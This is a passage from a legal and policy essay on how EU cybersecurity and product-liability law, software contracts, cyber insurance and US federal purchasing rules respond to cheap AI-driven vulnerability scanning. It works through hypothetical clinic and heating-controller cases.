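The vendor does not automatically have to fix all three before the release, because the rule applies "on the basis of the cybersecurity risk assessment". Freshfields' *Product Risks Today* (2026), a law firm's account of the July guidance, explains that a vendor can weigh a flaw's severity, ease of exploitation and potential harm against a genuine reason for delaying the repair, such as fixing several flaws together in a slightly later release. But cost, commercial strategy and the vendor's appetite for risk do not by themselves justify leaving a known flaw unfixed.

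The Commission's guidance is stricter than Hand's formula, which would excuse a vendor from repairs that cost more than they save. Under the guidance, a vendor could not leave known, exploitable flaws unfixed for that reason alone. It would need an argument about the danger the flaws posed or the consequences of fixing them immediately.

### How often the release rule applies

The rule about known flaws applies when a vendor first places a product on the EU market. For downloaded software, that happens once for each version, however many copies the vendor sells later. In an example from the European Commission's draft, a company releases version 1.0.0 on 1 January 2028 and a minor update, version 1.0.1, on 15 January. Every copy of both versions counts as placed on the market on 1 January.

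If the company finds a serious flaw on 20 January, further downloads do not break the release rule, but the company must fix the flaw without delay. For hardware, however, the release rule applies to each unit separately. A router unit that a company first supplies in 2029 should already have all the security patches available by then, even if the model dates from 2028.

The release rule therefore applies mainly when a vendor launches a product or substantially modifies one. Security patches usually don't count as substantial modifications, so a vendor can fix many bugs found by AI without repeating its conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets the Act's requirements. A patch can count if it creates new risks, for instance by giving outsiders access to a part of the system they couldn't reach before.

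### Whether effective testing includes AI

The Act requires vendors to run a sound process but does not demand flawless products. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) calls this a "smart bet" but argues that AI agents break the assumptions behind it. The objection is serious because attackers can use a flaw whether or not the vendor knew about it, so a vendor could comply with the release rule and still ship a product that a cheap scan would have shown to be dangerous.

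The Act's best answer to that objection is the duty to apply "effective and regular tests and reviews", which lasts throughout the support period. According to Orrick, under the July guidance vendors should regularly review whether new threats or vulnerabilities require different tests, rather than mechanically repeat the same ones. The frequency should depend on the product's risks.

There is a good case that the Act's requirement for effective testing will come to include AI scanning for many products. If criminals can find flaws in a product with a cheap model, they are a new threat, and a test that misses those flaws is hard to call effective. The European Commission has also weakened the excuse that European companies cannot get the best American models. Its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in July, says that AI tools already available, including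 open-source ones, could strengthen the EU's defences. The Commission plans separate guidance on how AI companies should give European organisations access to more advanced models.

A vendor could reply that the guidance mentions new threats and vulnerabilities, not new testing tools, and that the Act is meant to be technology-neutral. It could also show that ordinary tests and human review found as much in its code as AI tools did. That defence would be persuasive if the vendor had compared the methods, but much weaker if it had used the same scanner since 2024 because nobody had told it to change.

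Harmonised standards could settle much of this argument. These are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU cites one in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a vendor following it meets the requirements it covers. About 41 standards are in preparation, according to *European Commission guidance on the CRA* (2026), an independent guide from cyberresilienceact.eu. In July the Commission drafted a change that would move the deadline for the two main ones, on secure development and vulnerability handling, to 31 October 2026. Standards for particular product types were due by 31 December 2026, and the remaining general ones by 30 October 2027. As of 27 July, the EU had not cited any of them.

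It is unclear whether these standards will mention AI testing, or how much automated testing they will expect. A standard that only required regular testing would not settle the dispute about AI. One that listed acceptable methods and left out AI would give vendors a safe harbour much like Ohio's. It would be best to require testing that finds the kinds of flaw an attacker could easily find. Auditors would find this harder to check than a list of methods, but it would go out of date more slowly.

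National governments cannot require an AI scan before a vendor sells a product, because the Act bars them from adding their own cybersecurity conditions for releasing a product. Authorities can still act against a product that complies with the Act but poses a significant risk, for example to people's health or to essential services.

### Reporting exploited vulnerabilities

A vendor must report an actively exploited vulnerability, meaning one for which there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. *The Baby Steps of the European Union Vulnerability Database* (2026) compares these vulnerabilities to those in the US catalogue on which CISA bases many of its deadlines. A vendor whose AI scanner finds a flaw and writes a working exploit for it does not have to report the flaw if nobody has used it to attack a customer.

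The deadlines start when the vendor becomes aware of the exploitation. Thomas Murray's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a briefing from a risk consultancy, explains that a vendor is aware once it has a reasonable degree of certainty after a prompt initial assessment. The vendor then has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other protective measure becomes available.

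In one version of the clinic example, thieves strike on 20 February 2027, before a patch exists. Suppose the vendor confirms the attack at 9 a.m. on 22 February. Its early warning is due by 9 a.m. on 23 February and its fuller notification by 9 a.m. on 25 February. If it releases the patch on 1 March, the final report is due by 15 March. Severe security incidents that affect a product have the same first two deadlines, but the final report is due a month after the fuller notification.

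The vendor submits its report through a single platform run by ENISA. The platform sends it to a national incident response team and normally to ENISA at the same time. The national team shares it with its counterparts in other countries where the product is available.

The reporting duty covers products on the market before September 2026, and it continues after their support period ends. But a vendor does not have to report exploitation that it knew about before 11 September, according to Addleshaw Goddard. A vendor must report a flaw in a third-party component only if an attacker has exploited it in the vendor's own product.

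Vendors also have some freedom over how hard they look for attacks. Sorena's *EU Cyber Resilience Act FAQ* notes that the Commission gives customer reports, threat intelligence and automated monitoring as examples of how a vendor might learn that a flaw is being exploited, but does not require vendors to use all three.

The reporting platform opened on 11 September 2026. ENISA was still updating the instructions in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) in mid-October, but it does not appear to have published how many reports it has received or how many were late. Lateness will be difficult to measure because, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), the form for exploited vulnerabilities opened without a field for when the vendor became aware. An authority checking whether a vendor met the 24-hour deadline will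 have to ask for the vendor's records.

### Sistany's claim about what vendors know

Sistany argued in September 2026 that no regulation that applies to vendors is triggered by what they know internally, and that every one is triggered only when somebody else exploits the flaw. This is correct for the reporting duty, and for the Act as a whole until 11 December 2027. Today a vendor can find a critical flaw, record it and ship the product without breaching the Act, though it may breach other laws.

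After that date the claim is too broad. Sistany accepts that from December 2027 vendors will have to handle vulnerabilities, but he calls this a duty to follow a procedure, not a duty to fix a particular flaw before a particular release. He does not discuss the rule about known exploitable vulnerabilities, which can require such a fix. Under the Commission's draft guidance, the vendor's own tests can make a flaw known, so the rule can apply even if nobody outside the company knows about it.

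Sistany's explanation for the pattern holds up better than the claim itself. He argues that regulators tie duties to attacks because they can observe attacks but not what a company's engineers know. The Act gives authorities only a partial view of that knowledge. Vendors must document the vulnerabilities they become aware of, and an authority can demand internal documents if it gives reasons. But vendors write and keep those records themselves, and the records don't go to the authority automatically, whereas federal agencies' scan results go automatically to CISA's dashboard.

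An authority will probably ask for the records only after an attack. It might then discover that the vendor had found the flaw months before the release, in which case the vendor would have broken the rule on the day it released the product. A vendor that never scanned would have no such record, which gives companies a reason not to scan.

A compliance specialist suggested to Sistany that the reporting duty might encourage earlier repairs, because a vendor that fixes a flaw before anyone exploits it never has to send a 24-hour warning about it. Sistany agrees that the duty could change which flaws a vendor fixes first, but doubts that it would increase the number its engineers can fix. He adds that vendors would favour the flaws outsiders are most likely to find over deeper ones in the product's design, though he concedes that this bias would shrink if AI made the deeper flaws easy for outsiders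 to find too.

### Volunteers, stewards and the vendors that depend on them

The volunteer who wrote the clinic's search component has no duties under the Act, because they give the code away and make no money from it. Asking for donations does not change that unless the donations are in effect a price for using the software. Someone who only contributes code to another person's project is not responsible for that project either.

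The Act creates an intermediate category for open-source software stewards. These are organisations, such as some foundations, that give sustained support to free software intended for commercial use and play a main role in keeping it viable. A steward must have a cybersecurity policy, cooperate with authorities and, to the extent that it helps develop the software, report exploited vulnerabilities. It does not face fines under the Act. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy complains that the July guidance did not exempt organisations that give only incidental support, so some companies that help a project may be unsure whether they have become its steward.

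The vendor that builds the volunteer's component into a product must exercise due diligence. The Act's introductory recitals list several ways to do this: checking for the CE mark that shows compliance with EU rules, reviewing the component's security update history, searching public vulnerability databases, and running extra security tests. The appropriate amount of checking depends on the risk. A hobbyist's component has no CE mark under the Act and may have few updates or database entries, so testing the code may be the only useful check. AI makes testing cheaper, and a vendor would have little excuse for skipping it on a component that handles every patient search.

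A vendor that finds a flaw in a component must fix the flaw in its own product and tell the maintainer. If the vendor has written a patch, it must share that too. It can't wait for a volunteer maintainer to act, because its duties cover the whole product, including free components.

These rules could add to the flood of AI reports that maintainers already face. If 300 vendors use the search component and scan it before the December 2027 deadline, each could find the same flaw and report it separately. Under the July guidance, a vendor need not report a flaw if it can confirm that the maintainer already knows about it, but vendors often cannot confirm this while the flaw is secret. Vendors should also follow a project's own reporting rules, but this will help larger projects more than a volunteer who has never written any.

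The duty to share patches could partly make up for this. A tested patch from a vendor's engineers is far more useful to an overloaded maintainer than another report. The maintainer can still reject the patch, in which case the vendor would have to maintain its own modified copy or protect its product another way.

Publishing a flaw before a patch exists would put more pressure on vendors. If one of the many unfixed open-source flaws that Anthropic has reported enters a public database, it becomes known to every vendor that uses the affected component, including those that never scanned it. From December 2027, a vendor about to launch a product with that flaw will have to repair the component itself, block attacks that exploit the flaw, remove the feature, or justify releasing the product anyway. A small vendor with dozens of open-source components could face several such decisions before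 one release.

In a July factsheet, the European Commission announced a pilot campaign, planned for the last quarter of 2026, to speed up patching of critical open-source software. The campaign is unlikely to help with the clinic's search component, which is critical only to the few hundred companies that use it.

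## The EU Product Liability Directive

The Cyber Resilience Act lets authorities fine a vendor, but the fine does not compensate people harmed by an insecure product. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) lets those people claim compensation from the vendor without proving that anyone was careless. It replaces a directive from 1985 and covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026.

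Liability under the Directive does not depend on fault, so it sets no standard of care for AI bug finding to raise. A vendor that scanned its code diligently and missed a flaw can owe as much in damages as one that never looked. But AI could take away one of the vendor's main defences, that nobody could have discovered the flaw.

### Which countries have adopted the rules

The Directive works through national laws, which all 27 member states must have in force by 9 December. A late-summer survey by the law firm Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), found that Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had finished theirs and that twelve other states had drafts. It found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that Germany's parliament passed its law in October. Austria looks certain to be late. *Neue Produkthaftung*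 (Januschewsky, 2026) reported on 4 December that the government had consulted on a draft until 12 November but had not yet sent parliament a bill.

The delay matters because a directive does not by itself bind private companies. Until Austria implements the Directive, a victim there will mostly have to rely on the old law. Austrian courts must interpret that law in line with the Directive as far as the law's wording allows.

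The Directive originally applied to products placed on the market "after 9 December", while the old rules covered only those placed before that day, so neither covered a product launched on 9 December itself. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) closed the gap by changing the Directive's date to 8 December.

Older products stay under the 1985 rules. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a substantial modification or update may bring an older product under the new rules, but that an ordinary security patch should not.

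### Software as a product

Lawyers long disagreed about whether software was a product under the 1985 directive. The European Union's new *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) counts software as a product, whether it sits on a device or runs in the cloud, according to the recitals. The directive therefore covers the clinic's vendor even if the vendor hosts the appointment system, which the Cyber Resilience Act would generally leave out. It also covers the maker of an insulin pump.

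The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so a volunteer who writes an open-source search component is not liable for its defects. A vendor that builds the component into its product is liable for defects in the component as well as in the rest of the product. A developer can lose the exemption by charging for the software, or by supplying it in exchange for personal data that the developer uses for purposes beyond improving the software's security or compatibility.

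A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that the public at large is entitled to expect. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including "safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements". A vulnerability can make a product defective, but not every vulnerability will. For example, people are entitled to expect that a stranger cannot unlock their front door over the internet, but probably not that a music player will never crash.

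AI may affect these expectations too. If any teenager can find a way into a door lock with a public tool, a court is unlikely to accept that the public should tolerate the flaw. However, a product is not defective merely because a better one exists or because its maker later improved it. So a vendor that fixes 300 flaws after its first AI scan has not thereby admitted that the earlier version was defective.

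### What victims can and cannot recover

| Loss | Does the Directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| Damage to property | Yes, unless the owner uses it only for work |
| Damage to the defective product, or to a larger product its maker built it into | No |
| Destruction or corruption of data | Yes, unless the owner uses the data for work, even partly |
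| Theft or leak of data | Not by itself |
| Purely financial loss | Not by itself |
| A company's own losses | No |

The new directive sets no minimum claim for property damage, whereas the old rules made victims bear the first €500. Victims can also recover financial losses that follow from covered damage, such as wages lost after an injury or the cost of restoring deleted family photographs. If they have a free backup of the photographs, they may have no loss to recover.

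The exclusions remove most of the losses that make software failures expensive. If the clinic loses a week's bookings when its system crashes, it gets nothing under the Directive, and neither would an airline in Delta's position. If thieves copy the patients' records, the patients would normally have to claim under the GDPR. If an intruder deletes the records, the clinic has no claim because it uses the records for work. But if an intruder alters a patient's recorded allergy and a doctor injures the patient as a result, the patient does have a claim. The result is close to that of the American economic loss rule, although the EU reached it by listing the kinds of damage the Directive covers.

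The Directive could cover psychological harm caused by a data breach. If thieves publish a patient's psychiatric notes and the patient develops a severe depression that a doctor certifies, the depression might count as a personal injury, although according to the recitals an invasion of privacy does not "by itself" create liability. No court has yet decided this.

### Whether anyone could have discovered the flaw

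Under the development risk defence, a vendor escapes liability if it proves that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow the defect to be discovered. The recitals define this state as the "most advanced level of objective knowledge accessible", regardless of what the vendor itself knew.

The wording comes from a case about the 1985 directive, *Commission v United Kingdom* (C-300/95). Britain's version of the defence depended on whether a producer of similar goods "might be expected to have discovered the defect". The European Commission complained that this turned strict liability into a test of reasonable conduct. In 1997 the EU's Court of Justice dismissed the complaint because the Commission had not shown that British courts would apply the law in that way. But the Court also explained that industry practice is irrelevant to the defence, and that the producer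 is presumed to know the most advanced science of the day, provided that the knowledge was accessible.

The Court's adviser in the case, Advocate General Tesauro, illustrated accessibility with the example of research by a scholar in Manchuria, published only in Chinese in a local journal. He thought it unrealistic to expect a European manufacturer to know about it. Claude Mythos Preview was similarly hard to access in April 2026, when few organisations could use it. A scanner on sale to any business customer, however, is plainly accessible.

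This is much harsher for a vendor than Hand's comparison of cost and risk in negligence. A company with three employees cannot rely on the defence by showing that it could not afford a scan. The number of runs also matters less, because the test is whether the flaw could be discovered, and the Directive sets no budget for the search. Cost might still matter in extreme cases, since a vendor could argue that a €50 million search was not accessible to anyone in practice.

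A vendor could argue that "knowledge" means published science, not what a computer search would have revealed if someone had run it. The vendor would add that nobody knew about the flaw because nobody outside the company could read its private code. This argument would probably fail, because the defence concerns whether existing knowledge was good enough to discover the defect, and a method of searching code is technical knowledge even before anyone applies it to a particular program.

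A better reason to doubt that AI will change much is that the defence may already have been nearly useless for software. In 1995 Germany's Federal Court of Justice refused the defence in a case about a mineral-water bottle that had exploded because of a fine crack, since bottlers knew that such cracks occurred even if they could not detect every one. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), the English High Court took the same approach to blood infected with hepatitis C. The suppliers knew about the risk, so they could not use the defence even for the period when they had no test to identify infected bags. By that reasoning, a vendor that knows programs often contain SQL injection flaws cannot use the defence for one it missed, with or without AI.

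By contrast, a Dutch court accepted the defence in 1999 for blood infected with HIV, because no available test could have detected the virus in that donation. If courts follow this approach for software, better tests will make the defence harder to establish. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw might once have qualified, although a patient enough expert could always have found it by reading the code. A vendor with a comparable flaw would now struggle to prove that it could not be discovered.

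AI will therefore probably matter most as evidence, since the claimant's expert could defeat the defence by using AI to find the defect. The vendor bears the burden of proving that no accessible method would have found it, which is hard to do.

### The date that counts

A product's age matters less than it used to. Under the 1985 directive, the test was what was scientifically discoverable when the producer put the product into circulation. The new text refers to that time "or" the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control, which lasts as long as the manufacturer is able to supply updates.

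The defence is more naturally read as requiring a vendor with a working update system to show that the flaw was undiscoverable throughout the period of control, since the recital devoted to the defence mentions only that period. A vendor that released software in 2027 and still controlled it in 2031 would then have to show that the bug-finding tools of 2031 could not have found the flaw. The vendor could argue in response that the word "or" lets it choose the earlier date.

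On that reading, if a new model makes a flaw discoverable on Monday and a hacker exploits it on Wednesday, the vendor loses the defence even though it had only two days to write, test and distribute a patch. A sympathetic court might hold that the product was not defective because the public was not entitled to expect a repair so quickly. But this would be difficult if the flaw had made the product unsafe from the start.

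A vendor may still control a product after ending support, because the definition of control depends on whether the vendor can send updates, not whether it has promised to. But victims generally lose the right to claim ten years after the product was placed on the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear, unless they have already sued. Ordinary updates do not restart the period.

A vendor could shorten its exposure to liability by selling devices that nobody can update. This would be a poor strategy, since a court might well find an internet-connected lock defective because it can't be updated.

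Some countries do not offer the defence. Member states may keep existing exclusions if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. They may also introduce new ones for specific categories of product, if these are proportionate and serve a public interest. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026) lists nine states that have chosen to retain the defence in laws or drafts, including Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden. Finland's draft continues its long-standing exclusion, and Luxembourg has also excluded the defence in the past. Hungary limits it for medicines and Germany for genetically engineered products, but neither restriction affects ordinary software. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that such differences may encourage claimants to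 seek out the most favourable court.

### Missing security updates

Manufacturers also have a defence if the defect probably did not exist when they placed the product on the market. This rarely helps with a coding error, which has usually been there since release. It could help if the product became unsafe later, for instance because researchers broke an encryption method that was secure at the time of sale.

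The Directive removes that defence when the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control, or from a lack of updates "necessary to maintain safety". It does not oblige anyone to issue updates, but a vendor that stops patching risks paying for the damage that a patch would have prevented.

Under the recitals, a vendor should not be liable for a missing update if it supplied a patch that the owner did not install. A court can also reduce or reject a claim if the victim negligently ignored the patch. But if the intrusion at the clinic led to a patient's injury, the defect would be the original coding error. The clinic's 19-day delay in installing the patch would not reduce what the vendor owes the patient, because it was a third party's omission. The vendor would probably have to pay the patient in full and then try to recover part of the money from the clinic under national law.

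A hacker's crime does not reduce the vendor's liability either. The recitals give exploiting a vulnerability as their example of a third party's act that leaves the vendor's liability unchanged.

### Scan records as evidence

Claimants must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. In many European countries they have had little access to a company's internal documents. Under the Directive, a claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to make the company disclose relevant evidence. The court must keep the disclosure proportionate and can protect trade secrets. It can also order the company to present technical material in an understandable form.

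Countries are implementing the directive's disclosure rules differently. According to Freeman and colleagues, Denmark's draft lets courts order a company to compile existing information into new documents. Finland's draft confines orders to how the company presents existing evidence, and rules out fines for refusing to comply. Reed Smith warns that many member states do not protect communications with in-house lawyers, so having them supervise a scan may not keep the results confidential.

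If a company does not comply, the court must presume that its product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of that defect.

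A further presumption helps claimants in cases involving complex technology. If proving the defect or the causal link would be excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant has to show only that the defect or link is likely. Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording for this presumption, and Reed Smith questions whether the Directive allows that. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

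Sistany calls a finding that a vendor has rated, documented and deferred "unusually good evidence of both defect and foreseeability". Foreseeability matters less under the Directive, since a claimant does not have to prove that the vendor foresaw anything. But the record defeats the development risk defence, because a vendor cannot maintain that a flaw was undiscoverable when its own scanner found it. The record may also describe the route of attack, which helps to prove causation.

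Scan records can also help a vendor. If it ran several strong models many times and none found the flaw, it has some evidence for the defence that a vendor that never scanned would lack. Not scanning also protects a vendor from liability less than it would under a rule based on what the vendor knew, because the claimant's expert can run the scan instead.

### A hacked heating controller

Suppose a German family buys an internet-connected heating controller that its maker placed on the market in February 2027. In January 2029, while the family is away, a hacker sends the controller a malformed login message. The controller accepts it without a password, and the hacker switches off the heating during a hard frost. The pipes burst. The family's expert copies the software from the device and finds the flaw in an hour with an AI tool that anyone can buy.

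The flood caused €17,000 of damage to the floors and furniture. It also destroyed a €1,200 laptop that the family used for both work and leisure, a €900 printer used only for a business, and the €250 controller. The family can claim €18,200, which covers everything except the printer and the controller. If the maker is outside the EU, they can claim from the importer instead.

The family should easily prove that the unit was defective, since the public is entitled to expect that strangers cannot turn off its heating. They cannot rely on a breach of the Cyber Resilience Act's main duties, which do not cover a unit placed on the market before 11 December 2027. For a unit from 2028, they could gain a presumption of defect by proving that the maker launched it with a known exploitable flaw, if the court accepted that the Act's rule against such flaws was meant to prevent this kind of damage.

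**Causation.** The controller's log shows an outside command at two in the morning. Without a log, the family could argue that frozen pipes are typical damage from a controller that strangers can switch off. The maker could answer with evidence that the flaw didn't cause the damage, because the boiler had failed or the intruder had used a password stolen from the family.

**Defences.** The faulty code was in the controller from the beginning, so the maker cannot argue that the defect arose later. It might argue that no tool available in February 2027 could have found the flaw. That argument fails if a model from that time finds it in three hours. If only newer models can find it, the outcome depends on which date counts, and the maker will probably lose because it could still send updates in January 2029. Being too small to afford the tool is no defence. Nor are terms of sale that exclude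 liability, because the Directive overrides them.

The maker would have its best defense if it had released a patch in November 2028 and the family had ignored repeated requests to install it. A court could then reduce the award or refuse it.

The family would probably claim on their home insurance. The Directive lets an insurer that has paid them take over their claim, so the maker could face a well-funded opponent trying to recover what it paid out for hundreds of similar floods.

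## Contracts, insurance and government purchasing

The Product Liability Directive does not cover a company's own losses, so a business harmed by faulty software usually has to rely on its contract and its insurance. These private terms can change much faster than case law. A bank can ask a supplier for AI scanning when their contract comes up for renewal, and an insurer can add a question to next year's application form. Payment card companies have long required businesses that handle card data, through their contracts, to follow a common security standard, which includes quarterly scans and a one-month limit for installing critical patches. In 2009 Nevada passed a law requiring businesses that accept cards to follow the current version of that standard.

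### How ordinary clauses take on new meaning

Many software contracts promise "commercially reasonable" security or security that meets "industry standards". The meaning of each phrase depends largely on what comparable companies do, since neither specifies a tool.

*Patco Construction v. People's United Bank* illustrates how a court might apply such a phrase. In 2009 thieves transferred $588,851 out of a Maine builder's bank account. Under a statute on bank transfers, the bank could pass the loss to its customer only if its security procedure was commercially reasonable. In 2012 the federal appeals court in Boston held that it was not. The bank's software had rated the transfers very risky, but nobody was monitoring the ratings, and other banks had adopted stronger checks. A court interpreting a software contract could reason similarly about a vendor that did not read its scanner's warnings,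 or that was one of the few not to scan at all.

The parties may disagree about which year's practice counts. If the clinic and its vendor signed a five-year contract in 2024, the vendor can argue that "industry standards" means 2024 standards. The clinic has the better argument if the vendor promised to maintain security throughout the contract. Careful drafters avoid the dispute by writing "then-current industry standards" or by naming a dated version of a published standard.

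**Warranties about known flaws.** A vendor may warrant that, to its knowledge, the product has no serious vulnerabilities. A vendor whose scan has confirmed ten that it has not fixed cannot safely sign without disclosing them. Some contracts define knowledge to include whatever a reasonable inquiry would have revealed. Once most vendors scan their code with AI, one that has not will struggle to show that its inquiry was reasonable. The more common warranty, that the product contains no viruses or other malicious code, does not help the clinic, because the flaw in its search box was an accident.

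Since 2016 many US federal contracts have required contractors to "identify, report, and correct information and information system flaws in a timely manner". Cheap scanning could raise the number of flaws a contractor is expected to find, and faster attacks could mean that contractors have to act sooner to count as timely.

Fixed deadlines become harder to meet when a vendor finds more flaws. Suppose a contract allows 30 days to fix each high-severity flaw, and the vendor's engineers can fix 20 a month. They could easily keep up with an old scanner that found 12 a month, but if a new one confirms 50 at once, they will miss the deadline for 30 of them. A vendor will also impose unnecessary deadlines on itself if it adopts Claude's severity ratings, because Claude gives high ratings much more often than maintainers do.

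**Audit rights.** A customer whose contract entitles it to see security assessment results could already ask for AI scan reports. The vendor has good reason to offer only a summary, because anyone who stole the full list could use it to attack the product. Sistany suggests that buyers ask for a product's remediation coverage at release, which would give them useful information without revealing where the flaws are.

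Customers may also want to run their own checks. Schneier, in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, expects AI tools to become able to find flaws in a shipped product without its source code. But software licences commonly forbid customers to reverse-engineer a program, so the clinic might need the vendor's permission. Schneier adds that licences would also have to change before customers could use AI to patch the software they buy, which would raise questions about compatibility and liability.

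Common use of AI scanning may affect whether a vendor can rely on a contractual cap on its liability. Many contracts lift the cap for gross negligence, and in many states gross negligence can defeat a cap even without such a clause. In *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992), an alarm company's dispatcher had disregarded fire signals from a Manhattan skyscraper. New York's highest court held that a jury could find this grossly negligent, and that if it did, the contract's limit on damages would not protect the company. A vendor that ignores a critical finding from its scanner is in a similar position to that dispatcher.

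Simon and colleagues advise companies to prepare for commercial contracts that include "representations regarding the use of AI-enabled tools". This is a law firm's forecast, and they quote no contract that already contains such a term.

### What cyber insurers ask and exclude

Insurers have asked about patching for more than a decade. Columbia Casualty asked Cottage Health, a Californian hospital operator, whether it checked for security patches at least weekly and installed them within 30 days. Cottage said yes. After patients' records became accessible on the internet, Columbia sued in 2015 to recover the $4.125 million it had paid towards a settlement. It argued that the policy required Cottage to keep up the practices described in its application, and that Cottage had not done so. A federal judge dismissed the suit without ruling on this argument, because the parties had not first tried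 to settle their dispute out of court.

A company can lose its whole insurance policy by giving the insurer a wrong answer about its security. In 2022 Travelers asked a court to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer, because the company had said it used multifactor authentication but used it only to protect its firewall. The company agreed to the cancellation.

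Insurers can also reduce cover gradually. Chubb has offered an endorsement, a change to the standard policy, that gives customers 45 days to patch a flaw after it appears in the US government's vulnerability database. If an attacker exploits the flaw after that, the customer bears part of the loss, and its share grows at 90, 180 and 365 days. The clinic's 19 days would be well within the limit, but the 43-day median for known exploited flaws would barely meet it.

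If an insurance policy sets a 45-day deadline from the publication of each flaw, AI bug finding gives policyholders more work without any change to the policy's wording. If researchers publish twice as many flaws, a policyholder has twice as many deadlines to meet. Flaws that a vendor finds but keeps secret add no deadlines.

Since Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, insurers and brokers have mostly discussed how terms might change. *Cyber insurers reassess AI exposure as Mythos shifts focus to policy coverage* (Garlick, 2026) reported that the first response centred on policy wordings and exclusions rather than prices. In June the broker Willis Towers Watson told risk managers to expect questions about the scope of cover and future prices, according to Airmic's *Will Claude Mythos impact the coverage and cost of cyber insurance?* (2026). *Does Project Glasswing Expose P&C Industry's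 Glass Jaw?*, a magazine article from the Casualty Actuarial Society, suggests that measures of a customer's vulnerability may become more important in pricing.

Insurers have been fairly calm. The insurer Coalition calls Mythos a turning point but rejects the idea that cyber risk is becoming uninsurable. CFC's *Why the cyber industry is talking about Mythos* (2026) argues that the same weaknesses, including unpatched systems, still drive losses, and that a surge of newly disclosed flaws will leave businesses less time to patch. If CFC is right, insurers have more reason to press operators for faster patching than to ask whether anyone has searched the source code with AI.

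Insurers may also stop relying on a yearly form. The trade publication Carrier Management (2026) describes underwriting as moving towards "active surveillance". An insurer that regularly scans its customers' public websites can warn them about unpatched flaws during the policy year. A plaintiff or the FTC could later use those warnings as evidence that a customer knew about a flaw.

### From an application form to a legal standard

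Multifactor authentication is an example of how an underwriting question can become a standard. After heavy ransomware losses, many insurers began requiring it around 2021. Companies that wanted cover adopted it, and by 2022 it was appearing in FTC complaints. This sequence does not prove that insurers caused the change, because New York's financial regulator had required multifactor authentication for some access since 2017. But if most insured companies use a precaution, a defendant can hardly argue that it is unknown or impractical, and a promise to follow "industry standards" probably includes it.

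AI scanning could spread in the same way, but probably through applications for the professional liability insurance that software vendors buy, because the clinic cannot scan code it does not own. An insurer could ask whether the vendor scans each release with AI, how it confirms findings and how many serious ones it leaves unfixed. The last question matters most, because a vendor could scan every release without fixing anything.

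Insurers have less power to require AI scanning when they compete for customers. If one insurer requires it and a rival offers similar cover without it, the vendors that most need to improve will choose the rival.

### The US government as a buyer

From 2022 the White House required federal agencies to get a signed statement from software producers about their development practices. *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate in Favor of a Risk-Based Approach*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that producers had to confirm they followed certain practices from NIST's framework for secure development. The standard form included a statement that the producer checked for vulnerabilities with "automated tools or comparable processes", which could cover AI scanning without a change in wording.

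The requirement ended on 23 January 2026. Vought's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026) called it "unproven and burdensome" and left each agency to decide what assurance it needs. Crowell's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) notes that the Trump administration had already dropped a plan to write the form into the government's general purchasing rules. An agency may still ask for the form, and may also require a software bill of materials, which lists a product's components. That list could show that the clinic's appointment system contains the volunteer's search component, but not whether anyone has scanned that component.

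CISA's June directive on patching tells agencies to review their contracts so that contractors running or supporting their systems can help them meet the new deadlines. Wiley's lawyers, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*, expect contracting officers to add the requirements to statements of work. Sistany considers federal purchasing the fastest way to influence what vendors release, because it needs no new legislation. That route is fast, but terms copied from the directive would mainly cover patching known flaws.

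Cloud vendors already face specific terms. FedRAMP, the programme that certifies cloud services for federal use, had planned to make new vulnerability rules mandatory in June 2027. Six days after CISA issued its directive, FedRAMP (2026) moved the date up to 7 December 2026 and called the old monthly scanning insufficient. Vendors that are not ready can keep their certification until 7 March 2027 under a corrective plan, but FedRAMP will tell every agency about it. Vendors that are still not ready after that date lose their certification.

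FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) requires vendors to search persistently for vulnerabilities using "appropriate techniques", such as scanning, penetration testing and rewards for outsiders who report bugs. The list does not name AI, but it ends with "other relevant capabilities", so an assessor could come to expect AI scanning without an amendment to the rules. Under a related rule, vendors must assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless the vendors have evidence to the contrary.

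FedRAMP also recommends deadlines, which are shorter for more demanding classes of certification. These apply to flaws that attackers could probably exploit and could reach over the internet:

| Potential harm to agencies | Class B | Class C | Class D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 4 days | 2 days | 12 hours |
| Second highest | 8 days | 4 days | 2 days |
| Third highest | 32 days | 16 days | 8 days |
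| Fourth highest | 96 days | 48 days | 24 days |

The deadlines start once the vendor has evaluated the flaw, and the vendor can meet them by reducing the possible harm without removing the flaw. The exception is flaws in CISA's catalogue, which vendors should remove by CISA's date even if they have blocked every known attack.

FedRAMP requires vendors to manage and report "all detected vulnerabilities", including those they find in their own services. This is an important exception to Sistany's claim that no rule for vendors depends on what they know internally. However, the requirement is a condition of selling to the government, and it relies largely on vendors to report their findings honestly.

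### False promises to the government

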